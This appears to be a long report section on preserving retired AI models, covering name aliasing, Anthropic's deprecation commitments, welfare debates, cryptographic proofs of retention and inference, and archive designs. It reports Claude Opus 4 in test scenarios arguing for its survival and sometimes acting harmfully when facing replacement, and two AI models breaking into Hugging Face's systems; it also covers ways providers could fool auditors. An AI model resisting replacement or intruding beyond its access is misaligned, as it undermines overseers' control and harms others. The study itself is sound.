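A model's name can later become an alias for a different model. Google shut down Gemini 3 Pro Preview on 9 March 2026 and pointed its name to Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. xAI did the same with eight names at once, pointing them all to Grok 4.3, according to its *Grok Model Retirement on May 15, 2026*. One of the eight is "grok-4-0709", which looks like a dated snapshot. A tester who used that name in June 2026 was testing Grok 4.3, and anyone reading a record that gives only the name would attribute the score to the wrong model.

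Redirecting requests keeps a business's software working, but for research it is much worse than an error message, because nobody notices that the model has changed. Anthropic's API returns an error when a tester requests a retired model. Its undated model names stop working at the same time as the snapshots they point to, and OpenAI lists "gpt-5" and "gpt-5-2025-08-07" for shutdown on the same day. This wasn't always clear to customers. In *Clarification needed*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a developer asks whether the alias "gpt-5-mini" will keep working after its snapshot is shut down and, if so, which model it will point to.

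Developers also change which settings a tester can control. Anthropic's API version of 21 October 2026 rejects the temperature and two related sampling settings. Older API versions reject unusual values of these settings for Claude 4.7 and later models, though apparently not for earlier ones. Google deprecated the same three settings in July 2026. Many published tests set the temperature to zero to make answers more repeatable, and testers can no longer use that setting on Anthropic's newer models.

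In the best-known measurement of a model changing under one name, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou tested the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 on whether numbers were prime. Accuracy fell from 84% to 51%. An earlier version of their paper had reported a fall from 97.6% to 2.4%, but every number in that test was prime, so a model that always answered "not prime" would have scored zero. Part of that larger fall came from a change in which answer the model favoured. They could make this comparison because OpenAI still served both snapshots at the time.

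### What Anthropic has promised to keep

Anthropic made its promise on 4 November 2025 in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation*. The promise is narrower than a blanket commitment to preserve the company's models.

| Subject | What Anthropic promises | What it does not promise |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | To keep those of all publicly released models, and of models in "significant internal use" from then on | To keep training checkpoints, or models that it neither released nor used much |
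| Duration | At least the lifetime of the company | Anything after that |
| Report | To write a post-deployment report when it deprecates a model, and keep it with the weights | To publish the report |
| Interview | To ask the model about its development, use and deployment, and record all its answers, including any preferences about future models | To act on those preferences |
| Access | Nothing yet, though it is exploring ways to keep some models available | To let the public or researchers run a retired model |

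Anthropic doesn't define "significant", so outsiders can't tell which internal models the promise covers. The promise also mentions only weights. Anthropic says it wants to be able to make past models available again. That would also require the tokenizer, software and other components described in the previous section, but the company has not listed what it stores.

Anthropic tried out the interview on Claude Sonnet 3.6 before retiring it. The model's answers about its retirement were mostly neutral, and they included requests for a standard interview procedure and for more help for users attached to a particular model. Anthropic then wrote a standard procedure and a support page.

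Some users doubted that the neutral answers were typical. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, collected their comments in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*. Several had received much more emotional answers from the same model and thought that Claude models were more reserved with Anthropic's staff. Mowshowitz hesitates to treat either version as the real one, since a model adapts to its setting in both. He recommends combining many interviews by different people. Anthropic agrees that the setting can bias the answers.

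An archive should treat an interview as one evaluation run with one set of prompts. If the answers depend heavily on the interviewer, later researchers need the exact prompts and some interviews by outsiders for comparison. Outsiders have to conduct their interviews before the retirement date, because they usually can't interview the model afterwards.

### The exception for Claude Opus 3

Claude Opus 3, which Anthropic retired on 5 January 2026 but kept available, was the first model to go through the full process. Anthropic says in *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* that it intends to grant requests for API access liberally. During its interviews, the model asked for a way to share its "musings and reflections", and Anthropic gave it a newsletter, planned as weekly essays for at least three months. Staff review the essays before posting but don't edit them.

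The case proves that Anthropic can keep a retired model available on a smaller scale, but Anthropic says it is not committing to do the same for every model. It has retired seven more models since. Its list of retirements includes no exceptions for them, but it also leaves out the exception made for Opus 3.

Anthropic chose Opus 3 because many users loved it and researchers found its character unusually interesting. Those are reasonable grounds for choosing one model, but a research collection built this way would leave out the unremarkable models it also needs. Anthropic also decides which requests for API access to accept.

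### What other developers have said

Mowshowitz wrote in November 2025 that Anthropic's steps went beyond anything he had seen at other AI companies. The other developers' retirement notices are mostly about dates, replacements and prices.

- **OpenAI.** Its list of retirements has no commitment to keep weights. The possibility of "dedicated capacity" after a shutdown, mentioned in the previous section, implies that it keeps at least some of them for a time.
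- **Google.** Google's *Model versions* describes retired models as "permanently deactivated". This refers to access, and doesn't reveal whether Google deletes the files.
- **xAI.** Its notice of May 2026 explains where requests to the old names will go, which doesn't settle whether xAI keeps the old weights.
- **Meta.** It published the weights of its Llama models, so anyone with a copy can preserve those without a promise from Meta. This doesn't help with any model whose weights Meta keeps to itself.

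If a developer hasn't said whether it keeps retired models, that is weak evidence that it deletes them. Storing final weights costs very little, and developers have reasons to keep them, such as comparing new models with old ones. But without a public commitment, a developer can delete a model without breaking a promise, and outsiders might never learn of it.

### Four reasons to preserve a model

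Anthropic gives four reasons for concern about retiring models: research, users' attachment, safety and the models' possible welfare. Research is the least controversial. Anthropic acknowledges that researchers lose models they need for continuing and comparative studies, and the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström accepts this argument in *On model weight preservation*.

Users' attachment to a model gives its developer a commercial reason to keep it available, but whether it is a good reason beyond that is more doubtful. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, customers protested so strongly that it brought the old model back. It later withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT permanently, although more than 20,000 people had signed petitions against this. The Decoder reports that some users called the model a friend, while doctors linked it to psychotic episodes. Häggström regards the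 attachment as misguided, because GPT-4o tended to flatter people and could reinforce their misconceptions.

If GPT-4o did harm some users, that is as good a reason to let researchers study it as to withdraw it from the public. Its retirement date is also confusing. VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026* reported that access would end that month, but OpenAI still lists two dated snapshots until January 2027. The February date evidently applied to only some of the models people call GPT-4o.

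The safety argument starts from Anthropic's tests. In fictional scenarios, Claude Opus 4 learned that a new model would replace it and argued for its continued existence. It strongly preferred ethical means, but when the scenario ruled those out, it sometimes took harmful actions. Anthropic wants to train models to respond better and to make real retirements less threatening to them. Mowshowitz adds that future models will learn from their training data how developers treated earlier ones and may act accordingly.

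Häggström rejects this reason. He argues that if people adopt a policy because an AI might otherwise become dangerous, they should not have built and released that AI. This is a strong objection to relying on preservation for safety, but a weaker one to preservation as a cheap extra precaution, since the models already exist. But Anthropic gives no evidence that its promise makes harmful behaviour less common. Running the same scenarios with and without the promise in the prompt could test this.

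### The welfare argument

Anthropic calls possible harm to the models themselves its most speculative reason. The most detailed version of this argument is in *On Deprecations* (Tessera and Janus, 2025), from the research group Anima Labs. The paper uses "deprecation" to mean the end of public access and assumes throughout that the developer keeps the weights, so it objects to a practice that Anthropic's promise allows.

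One argument against retiring models is that what matters about a model is tied to its weights, because these carry its character from one conversation to the next. If conversations with the model involve any experience, ending access prevents all future experience of that particular kind. A successor doesn't continue it, since a new model can differ greatly in style and values. On this view, developers should avoid retiring models while so much is uncertain, because some of the losses are irreversible and preventing them costs little.

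One objection is that this would also make it wrong to discard any of the thousands of checkpoints from training. Tessera and Janus reply that most checkpoints continue into the next one, and that a discarded branch has hardly affected anyone, whereas a released model has formed relationships with its users. Restoring the model years later would not bring those relationships back. The reply avoids an absurd conclusion, but it makes much of the loss depend on the people involved, so a model that nobody had used would matter far less, even if it were capable of the same experiences.

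The programmer Simon Willison, whom Mowshowitz quotes, supports archiving weights but dismisses welfare as a reason for it. He describes current models as a "stateless bag of floating point numbers" and can't take seriously the idea that one has morally relevant preferences about being in service. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic's policy doesn't require anyone to believe that models are conscious. He is right about keeping the weights, because their research value is enough to justify it. Keeping every model in service for its own sake is much more expensive, and the case for it depends more on welfare.

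The welfare argument can also conflict with research. Janus, one of the two Anima Labs writers, is unsure whether developers should publish the weights of all models, and asks whether people would want their own brains to be open source. A researcher with the weights can retrain a model to behave badly or run it through thousands of distressing scenarios. Someone who took welfare seriously would want a trustworthy custodian to control access and refuse some experiments.

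### Is a promise for the life of the company enough?

Critics complain that Anthropic's promise gives outsiders no access and no assurance that the weights will survive. They are right about access. As Tessera and Janus put it, "Can bring back" is not "will bring back". For a researcher who wants to run a new test next year, weights that Anthropic never loads are no more useful than deleted ones. Keeping the weights still matters, because Anthropic could later decide to run the model, which deletion would make impossible.

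Anthropic says it retires models because the cost and complexity of serving them grow roughly in proportion to their number. A developer that releases eight models a year and serves each for 18 months runs 12 at a time, but if it never retired any, it would be running 80 after ten years. Anthropic lists 18 models in service and 20 retired versions, so serving them all would roughly double the number it runs.

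Tessera and Janus answer that most of the cost comes from maintaining software, not from computing power, which a developer can adjust to demand. This partly supports Anthropic, because each extra model needs maintenance however few people use it. Their better suggestion is to let Amazon Bedrock customers prepay for dedicated capacity, using a stored copy of the whole system that needs little upkeep. They also propose retiring models only when demand drops. They say Claude Sonnet 3.6 was more popular than several newer models when Anthropic retired it.

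Mowshowitz accepts that keeping all old models available at full speed and reliability would be impractical, though he admits he doesn't know the cost to within a factor of ten. He thinks developers should still keep major models available, at a higher price and with worse performance if necessary. This seems the most reasonable position. If a minimal service costs $420,000 a year per version, as the previous section assumed, running all 20 retired versions would cost about $8 million a year, and reviving them occasionally would cost far less. Anthropic's argument justifies ending ordinary commercial service, but not cutting researchers off entirely.

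The complaint about assurance is also largely right. Anthropic could lose the files, change its policy or delete a model, and outsiders currently have no way to check. A developer could address this with proofs of retention, which the next section explains. The promise also ends if the company does, and after a bankruptcy somebody else would need to take over the weights. Mowshowitz suggests that Anthropic commit now to handing them, in that case, to another organisation that would hold them until they are safe to release. A public promise is still better than none, because employees and journalists can hold the company to it.

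Häggström worries instead that the promise may be too strong. He imagines that a released model turns out, months later, to be extremely good at designing biological weapons. The developer would have to shut it down immediately, and keeping the weights might be reckless, because someone could steal them or an AI could copy them out. Anthropic's promise has no exception for this case, so he thinks the company should not have made it. A reader of his essay proposes moving such a model to an offline, high-security facility for study and deleting it on a fixed date.

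Keeping the weights offline would make theft much harder but not impossible. Deleting them would also achieve little if the developer ran a newer model with the same dangerous ability. Still, a preservation promise should specify who may order the deletion of a dangerous model and which records must survive. The developer could then keep the transcripts and test results, with any dangerous instructions removed, even if it had to destroy the model.

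## Checking that a stored model is intact and is the one that was tested

Outsiders can't currently check whether a developer has kept its promise to store a retired model. To rely on an archived model, they need evidence that the file still exists, that nobody has changed it, and that it contains the model the developer served or tested. Evidence for one of these claims may not support the others, because a developer could lose a file after publishing its fingerprint or keep an unaltered copy of the wrong model.

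### What a hash shows

A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint that a program calculates from a file. With SHA-256, a widely used method, the hash is always 32 bytes long, whether the file is one sentence or a 2-terabyte model. Anyone who hashes the same file gets the same result. Changing a single bit gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash.

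If a developer publishes a model's hash today and hands over a file in ten years, anyone can hash that file and compare. A match shows that the file is unchanged. Until then, the published hash is no evidence that the developer still has the file, because a developer could delete a 2 TB model file and keep only its 32-byte hash.

Hash checks are also stricter than researchers may want. If an engineer saves the same weights in a new file format, the hash changes even though the model is the same. An archive that converts its files should therefore record the hashes of both the original and the converted files, and somebody should check that the conversion preserved the weights.

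Juels and Kaliski (2007), in *PORs*, describe a simple way to check that a file still exists. Before the custodian (the organisation that holds the file) stores it, a checker picks a secret random key and calculates a hash from the key and the file. Years later, the checker reveals the key and asks the custodian for the same hash. The custodian couldn't have calculated the hash before learning the key, so a correct answer shows that it still has the whole file. Each key works only once.

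Juels and Kaliski reject this method for commercial storage because the checker has to keep an answer for every future check, and the custodian has to read the entire file each time. Both objections are weaker for model weights. Thirty annual checks require about 2 kilobytes of keys and answers, and reading 2 TB takes a few minutes at the disk speed assumed earlier. The method is less attractive for files in slow cold storage or for thousands of checkpoints.

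### How a proof of retrievability works

In a proof of retrievability, the custodian reads only a small part of the file but still convinces the checker that the whole file is recoverable. Juels and Kaliski's main version uses hidden test values called sentinels:

1. **Encoding.** The checker adds spare data for repairing small losses, encrypts the file, adds random sentinel blocks and shuffles everything in an order that depends on a secret key. The custodian stores the result and can't tell sentinels from other blocks.
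2. **Challenge.** The checker chooses some unused sentinels and sends their positions to the custodian.
3. **Response.** The custodian reads the blocks at those positions and returns them.
4. **Check.** The checker recalculates the sentinels from the key and compares them with the response.

A custodian that has deleted a fifth of the file has also deleted about a fifth of the sentinels, so it will almost certainly fail a challenge. In the paper's example, a 2-gigabyte file grows by about 15% and contains a million sentinels. That is enough for 1,000 challenges of 1,000 sentinels each, or one a day for almost three years.

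This design assumes that an owner gives a file to a custodian it doesn't trust. With a closed model, the developer is both owner and custodian. The sentinels depend only on the key, so a developer who knew it could delete the model and still answer every challenge. An independent auditor would have to choose the key and encode the file without revealing the key to the developer, which is awkward if the weights can't leave the developer's machines.

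A Merkle tree, which Juels and Kaliski mention as a less efficient alternative, needs no secret key. A program hashes every block of the file, then hashes the results in pairs until one hash, the root, remains. A 2 TB file in blocks of 4,096 bytes has about 488 million blocks and 29 levels of pairing. An auditor publishes the root. For each challenged block, the developer returns the block and 29 neighbouring hashes, and anyone can recalculate the root from them. A response for 300 blocks is about 1.5 MB.

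The challenged positions must be unpredictable, because a developer who knew them in advance could keep only those blocks. They could come from a random number that a public source publishes on the day of the challenge. The responses reveal small pieces of the file, so the developer should encrypt the stored copy before anyone builds the tree. The developer must then preserve the decryption key as carefully as the file.

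In *Remote Data Checking Using Provable Data Possession*, Ateniese, Burns and colleagues instead use a small tag for each block. The custodian can combine the challenged blocks and their tags into one response of slightly more than 1,000 bits, however large the file is. The owner can repeat these checks any number of times.

### How many blocks to check

If a share $f$ of the blocks is missing and the checker picks $c$ blocks at random, the chance of finding at least one missing block is

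$$P(\text{detect}) = 1-(1-f)^c.$$

With 1% missing and 300 blocks checked, this is $1-0.99^{300}$, or about 95%.

| Share of blocks missing | Detected with 300 checks | Detected with 460 checks |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |
| 1% | 95% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 26% | 37% |
| 0.01% | 3% | 4.5% |

The number of blocks to check hardly depends on the size of the file, so 460 are enough to find a 1% loss in a small file or a huge one. Ten annual checks, each of a new random sample of 460 blocks, find a lasting 0.1% loss with about 99% probability. But if only one of the 488 million blocks is missing, a check of 460 has about a one-in-a-million chance of finding it.

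Error-correcting codes can repair these small losses. The code in Juels and Kaliski's example turns each group of 223 blocks into 255 and can rebuild the group if up to 32 of the 255 are missing. If blocks are damaged and nobody knows which ones, it can repair up to 16. A 2 TB model grows to about 2.3 TB, which adds roughly $3.50 a year at the cold-storage price used earlier.

These codes can usually repair a loss small enough to escape the check, and the check easily detects a loss large enough to destroy the file. If 12.5% of all blocks are missing, 300 random checks are practically certain to find a missing one. In Ateniese and colleagues' evaluation, adding the codes with reasonable settings reduced the chance of a successful attack from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 billion.

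The shuffling matters because the code works on groups of blocks, and someone who knew which blocks belonged together could ruin a group by deleting 33 of them, with little risk of detection. A developer that encodes its own file knows the grouping. Random checks would still catch a developer that deletes much of a model to save money, but they might miss deliberate sabotage of a few blocks. The keyed hash of the whole file would catch both.

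A custodian that passes any of these checks can still refuse to release the file, as Juels and Kaliski point out. The checks also don't show how many copies exist, since a custodian with only one copy can answer every challenge.

### The proof-of-retention proposal

A 2026 proposal would apply these methods to retired AI models under the name "proof of retention". The developer would register a fingerprint when it archives a model, then regularly publish a short proof that it still has the matching file. The proposal compares this to a public notary or a register of deeds. Developers could start voluntarily, and standards bodies or regulators could later make the procedure official.

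According to the proposal, this is strictly safer than giving a copy to an escrow agent, because nobody makes a new copy. It is safer against theft, but not against loss. If the developer goes bankrupt or destroys its only copy, the public will learn that the model is gone but can't get it back.

The author also concedes a more basic weakness. A developer could register a file full of zeros, keep it for thirty years, and produce valid proofs throughout, because the fingerprint would match the file. Cryptography can't detect this, so a third party has to examine the file before registration. According to the author, the necessary cryptography already exists, but there is no auditor yet to do this examination.

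### What an auditor has to do at registration

The auditor should examine the model while the developer still serves it, since there will be no public service to compare it with later. The auditor first hashes the file with trusted software, then loads the model from that same file, because a developer could otherwise register one file and demonstrate another.

Next, the auditor gives the loaded model a set of prompts that the developer hasn't seen, and sends the same prompts to the public service through an ordinary customer account. If the developer runs both deterministically, with the same software and settings, the answers should match exactly. Otherwise the auditor has to compare them statistically. A file of zeros and most substitute models would fail immediately, but a very similar model might pass.

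Developers sometimes serve compressed copies of a model, and each copy has a different hash, so the auditor should find out which copies customers used. The auditor should register all of these copies, or at least record how the developer made them from the archived weights. The final statement should link each hash to the model's public identifier and its dates of service.

To connect the file to an old evaluation, researchers also need the hash in the evaluation record. Records in Every Eval Ever identify a model by its API name, which isn't enough, but testers could add the hash in a free-form field. If nobody recorded the hash, an auditor can rerun some of the old items and compare the outputs, though this gives weaker evidence.

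### Linking the served model, its tests and the archived file

Another 2026 proposal would create this link from the start. It takes its model from operating systems, where developers can publish a hash for every component so that customers can confirm they all have the same software. AI services usually provide nothing similar, so a model may change while its name stays the same. The proposal has three steps:

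- **An identity hash.** The developer includes a hash in the identifier of every snapshot it deploys, and others can replay the snapshot's answers under deterministic inference.
- **Protected test records.** The developer runs the tests for its system card, the safety report that comes with a model, inside protected hardware. The hardware records complete transcripts and hashes of the inputs.
- **Escrow with a release timetable.** The developer deposits a file with the same hash as the deployed model. It commits in advance to a release condition, for example that public models already exceed it on every tracked risk. Outsiders can then check the hash and the transcripts.

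An identity hash alone does not prove what a server is running, but protected hardware can check this. It isolates a program from the rest of the computer, hashes the software and files the program loads, and signs a statement about them with a key built into the chip. This is called attestation. Anthropic is researching a related use, in which only servers verified as trustworthy can read encrypted data.

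For an evaluation, the signed statement would show that a specific harness sent specific prompts to a specific model file and received the recorded answers. The developer couldn't remove an embarrassing answer without invalidating the signature, but it could still repeat the test and publish only the best run. If a model has a 10% chance of passing a safety test, 20 attempts give it an 88% chance of passing at least once. To prevent this, the developer would also have to announce each run in a public log before starting it.

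The record also depends on the chip. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) note in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* that protected hardware is fast but requires trust in its manufacturer and design.

The release condition is a sensible attempt to make escrow acceptable to developers, since releasing an old model adds little danger if public models can already do more harm. But the list of tracked risks includes only those its writers knew about. Somebody also has to decide when public models have caught up, and if they never do in one risk category, the stored model is never released. Who would hold the model is a separate problem.

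### Zero-knowledge proofs of inference

Until the release, a developer following the three-step proposal could use zero-knowledge proofs to prove that a particular model produced a particular answer without revealing the weights.

The developer first publishes a commitment, a fingerprint of the weights that it can later use in proofs. When the model answers a prompt, a proving program writes the whole calculation as equations between integers and shows that they all hold. Many of these equations contain very large sums, because every entry in a matrix product is a sum of products.

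Xia and colleagues describe sumcheck, a method for checking a claimed sum of $2^n$ terms in $n$ short rounds, so a sum of about a billion terms takes 30 rounds. In each round, the checker sends a random number and the prover replies with a simple polynomial. A prover with a wrong total would almost certainly give an inconsistent reply. For functions that are hard to write as sums, such as exponentials, the prover shows that each input-output pair appears in a fixed table. In published proofs, the random numbers usually come from hashes of the prover's earlier messages, so the checker doesn't have to be online to send them.

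Recent systems need much less computation to produce these proofs. zkLLM, from 2024, took about 13 minutes to prove one pass through a 13-billion-parameter model. In November 2026, Anthropic released a prototype called FlashProve (Help Net Security, *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, 2026). *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) presented another system the same month, which can handle longer texts but doesn't hide the weights.

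| System | Model tested | Proving time on one graphics chip | Proof size | Hides weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 13 billion parameters | 803 seconds for 2,048 tokens | Under 0.2 MB | Yes |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick: 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion active per token | About 9 seconds per 1,024 tokens, in batches | 19 MB | Yes |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B: 32 billion parameters | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | 141 MB | No |

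The systems used different chips and security settings, so the times are only roughly comparable. An earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens with the same Llama model as FlashProve, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026). The company Attestable reports 53 to 77 tokens per second with another model, but hasn't published its code.

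FlashProve still uses 72 to 94 times as much chip time as ordinary inference, but it is affordable for a short test. For 500 questions that each fill the 1,024-token limit, proving takes about 78 minutes, after a one-time preparation of 39 minutes. Together, these cost about $6 in chip time at the $3 an hour assumed earlier. The proofs take up 9.4 gigabytes, and checking them one after another takes about 2.4 hours on an ordinary processor with 24 threads.

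The main obstacle is now what the proofs cover. FlashProve can't handle an agent transcript with hundreds of thousands of tokens, and it works only with mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their weights for each token. By default, a proof checks only the token that follows the text. Another setting checks every token of a reply, but allows some tokens that weren't the model's top choice. Sable can handle 16,384 tokens and checks the whole reply, including random sampling. But each proof reveals a little about the weights, and about 19,000 proofs would reveal them completely, so Solberg recommends Sable for open-weight models.

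Both systems also prove the output of an integer version of the model, whereas developers normally serve models with floating-point arithmetic. Solberg reports that FlashProve's top token differed from the 16-bit model's at 6.8% and 9.4% of positions on two sets of text. If the differences were independent and occurred at the lower rate, a 100-token reply would match at every position about once in 1,100 attempts. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 ordinary replies matched the integer model at every position, which is consistent with this estimate.

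A developer therefore can't use these systems to prove that an old transcript came from its ordinary service. It would have to run the evaluation on the integer version, which may score slightly differently. Sable's integer versions of two Qwen3 models scored 1.4 and 1.6 percentage points below the originals on MMLU. The code also calls for caution because Anthropic, which has formally verified FlashProve's protocol, doesn't promise that the paper, the verified protocol and the running code all match.

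Zero-knowledge proofs could also strengthen the proof-of-retention proposal. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) describes a system in which a developer proves the performance of its committed weights on inputs that an auditor chooses. For a 512-token challenge, proving the operations that the system covers took 15.7 seconds for a model with 125 million parameters and 130.6 seconds for one with 13 billion. If the auditor sent new inputs every year, a developer that had stored a file of zeros instead of a model would fail. But a developer that had registered a different, equally good model would pass, so an auditor would still have to compare the registered model with the public service.

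### Cheaper checks of the calculation

Some methods check only part of the calculation. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes one in which the provider commits to all the model's internal activations in a Merkle tree. The checker picks a random output value and recalculates it from the previous layer's values and the correct weights, then does the same for one of those earlier values, and so on back to the input.

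The provider's extra work takes milliseconds instead of minutes. In experiments on an image classifier and Llama-2-7B, the method caught substitute models that behaved very differently from the claimed one. It doesn't reliably catch a slightly altered model, and it reveals some weights and activations.

*TOPLOC* presents another method, which stores a compact fingerprint of the model's activations, using 258 bytes for every 32 new tokens. Someone who has the model can later recalculate the activations and compare them with the fingerprint. In the paper's tests, this method produced no false positives or false negatives. Fingerprints for all 2.5 billion tokens in the HAL project's logs would have taken up only about 20 gigabytes. With them, researchers who later got access to a model's weights could check which transcripts came from that model. For closed models, the developer would have to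 create the fingerprints during the original test.

### Statistical tests of a hosted service

Outsiders can test a service without the developer's help by comparing its answers with those of the claimed model. Comparing only scores takes many items. Suppose the claimed model answers 71% of questions correctly and a cheaper substitute answers 66%. To detect the substitute 80% of the time, while wrongly accusing an honest service 5% of the time, a tester needs about

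$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.71\times0.29+0.66\times0.34)}{0.05^2} \approx 1{,}350$$

independent answers from each.

Tests that use the text of the answers need fewer. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) compares a sample of answers from the service with a sample from the claimed model. Let $x$ and $x'$ be answers from the claimed model, $y$ and $y'$ answers from the service, and $k$ a measure of how similar two answers are. The test estimates

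$$\text{MMD}^2 = E[k(x,x')] + E[k(y,y')] - 2E[k(x,y)].$$

If both samples come from the same model, answers are as similar across the samples as within them, so the result is close to zero. A simple choice for $k$ is based on the number of positions where the two answers have the same character.

With an average of 10 samples per prompt, the test's median detection rate across various changes to a model was 77.4%. The researchers then tested 31 commercial services that offered Llama models in summer 2024, and 11 gave answers that differed statistically from those of Meta's published weights. If the test wrongly flags 5% of services running the unmodified weights, chance would explain only one or two of the 11.

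*DiFR* (2025) describes a rank-based test that takes one answer per prompt from the service and typically 100 from a local copy of the claimed model. It uses the local model's probabilities to rank the service's answer against the local ones. If the models are the same, the ranks over many prompts should be evenly spread. A test with 200 prompts needs 200 paid requests and 20,000 local answers. The service never gets the same prompt twice, which makes the test harder to recognise.

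Both tests need a reference. Outsiders have no local copy of a closed model, so they can only compare the service's answers with ones they collected earlier. While the model is in service, an archive could store several answers to each of a few hundred prompts. Researchers could later use the same answers to check a revived copy.

A statistical difference doesn't prove that a provider swapped the model, because compression or a changed system prompt can also cause one. The tests can also miss a small change, a change that affects only prompts nobody tried, or a substitute that answers only a few requests. If a service sends 5% of requests to another model, a tester who sends 200 prompts gets only about 10 answers from that model.

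A provider may also recognise the auditor and use the approved model only for the auditor's requests. Anchuri and colleagues give the example of a company that serves a biased model to its customers and switches to an unbiased one during an audit. Auditors can make this harder by sending ordinary-looking prompts from ordinary accounts at irregular times.

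## One central archive or many separate ones

Regular checks can reveal that a stored model is missing, but nobody can replace it unless another copy exists. An archive's designers must therefore decide how many organisations hold each file and whether any of them can open it alone.

| Arrangement | For results | For models |
|---|---|---|
| One central archive | All testers upload their records and logs to one host | All developers deposit weights with one custodian |
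| Separate storage with a shared index | Testers keep their own logs, and a public catalogue links to them | Developers keep their own weights, and a catalogue lists what exists and how to apply for access |
| A few independent custodians | Several libraries or universities each keep the whole collection | Each custodian holds a full copy, or a share that is useless alone |
| Peer-to-peer copying | Anyone can download the files and pass them on | The same, for open-weight models |

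Evaluation results are much smaller than models and usually less secret. At about four bytes per token, the HAL project's 2.5 billion tokens of agent logs take up 10 gigabytes, while the trillion-parameter model assumed earlier takes up 2 terabytes, 200 times as much. Testers have already published many results, but a closed model's weights are among its developer's most valuable secrets.

### Results and their dependence on Hugging Face

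Every Eval Ever is in practice a central archive, because Hugging Face hosts its collection. Two senior members of Batzner and colleagues' team also work for Hugging Face. Two events in 2026 showed the risks of relying on one host.

The Straits Times' *Nvidia pays $16.4b for Hugging Face* reports that two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's internal systems in July. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the intruders reached some internal datasets and several credentials, but the company found no evidence that they had altered public models or datasets. This is the company's own finding. If another institution held a copy from before the break-in, anyone could check the finding by comparing the files. Every Eval Ever's records can include a hash for each file of item-level data, but this helps less than a separate copy, because an intruder who can change the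 file may also be able to change the hash.

In September, Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. Huang (2026), in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, counts more than 3 million models and 500,000 datasets on the platform. He promises that it will stay open to every model builder and won't require Nvidia's chips. Nvidia still expects to close the sale in the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026). The US Justice Department is looking into the purchase, including whether it would give Nvidia control of a basic channel for distributing AI, according to sources cited in NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*.

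Nvidia also develops models, so it would own the platform that stores outsiders' scores for its own models. Nothing suggests it would interfere with those scores. But a promise to keep a platform open does not guarantee that every dataset will be kept for thirty years, and a future owner may change the policy.

Other institutions can reduce this dependence by keeping full copies of the collection. Storing 10 gigabytes costs less than $3 a year at the ordinary cloud price used earlier. Copies are easy to combine because the records have random identifiers, which prevent files from two archives from overwriting each other. The custodians would mainly need to exchange new records, retraction flags and pointers to corrections. They should also save the online discussions about disputed records, since the records only link to them.

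Results for retired models should come first, because an outsider cannot repeat a run on a model that its developer no longer serves. Runs on available models can be inexpensive to repeat. Batzner and colleagues' lowest estimate for repeating all the runs in the collection is about $4,100, which assumes a very cheap model and no second model as a judge.

### When testers should keep their own logs

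Some logs contain personal data or secret test items, so testers can't give copies to everyone. A shared index lets other researchers find these logs without moving them. *A path towards AI-scale, interoperable biological data* (Aevermann, Califano and colleagues, 2025) proposes this for biology and points to the European Genome-Phenome Archive, which connects seven national nodes. Researchers can search the nodes through common descriptions while the data stays where it is. The paper acknowledges that this takes a lot of coordination.

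The links in an index also break easily. A research group may lose its funding, or the one person who knows where the logs are may leave. The group should therefore name a second institution to hold an encrypted backup and take over if the group closes.

A single catalogue is still useful when somebody withdraws or corrects a result. In *A Framework for Deprecating Datasets* (2021), Luccioni, Corry and colleagues found that several training datasets kept circulating after their makers had withdrawn them, and proposed a central repository to archive datasets and track changes and withdrawals. For evaluation results, one catalogue could track changes and withdrawals while several institutions store the files. *Knowledge preservation in the era of big science and AI* (2026) recommends a similar mix of shared standards and federated storage for science in general.

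### Leaving closed models with their developers

Developers now keep their closed models themselves. Anthropic has promised to keep its models' weights, but no common index shows outsiders what each developer holds. A useful index entry would give the model's exact identifier, its hash, its dates of service, the other stored components and the date of the last successful check. It would also explain how to apply for access.

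A small project called darsay is building an index of models that volunteers archive. Its website has boards where people can coordinate which models to save and record who has a copy, but it hosts no weights. A similar index of closed models would be cheap, and it wouldn't add theft risk because nobody would make another copy. But it wouldn't preserve a model whose developer lost or deleted the file.

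The cost of moving checkpoints is another reason to leave them where they are. Aevermann and colleagues put the fee for moving data out of a commercial cloud at $50,000 or more per petabyte. At $50,000 per petabyte, sending one model's final weights to a custodian costs about $100, while sending 100 resumable checkpoints (1.4 petabytes) costs $70,000.

Moving every developer's models into one archive would also mean that a single theft could leak them all. Suppose five developers each hold one model, and each has a 1% yearly chance of theft. Over thirty years, an average of 1.3 of the five models would leak, usually at different times. If one central archive held the only copies and had the same theft rate, the average would still be 1.3, but there would be a 26% chance of all five leaking together. But developers would keep their own copies too, so the archive's risk would add to theirs.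 A central archive might have better security than a small developer, but it would also attract more determined thieves.

### Johnson and Obradovich's proposals

In 2024, Johnson and Obradovich suggested several ways to keep old commercial models usable, which the vale.rocks essay reports:

- **Relief from penalties.** The law would ensure that developers "do not face penalties for providing ongoing access to outdated models".
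- **Access on request.** A developer would run an old model when somebody asked for it, and the user would pay for this and for monitoring. The price would also discourage people with no good reason to use the model.
- **A public or third-party host.** One organisation would run old models from many developers, which would lower the cost of each.
- **Publication.** Developers would publish the weights of old models.

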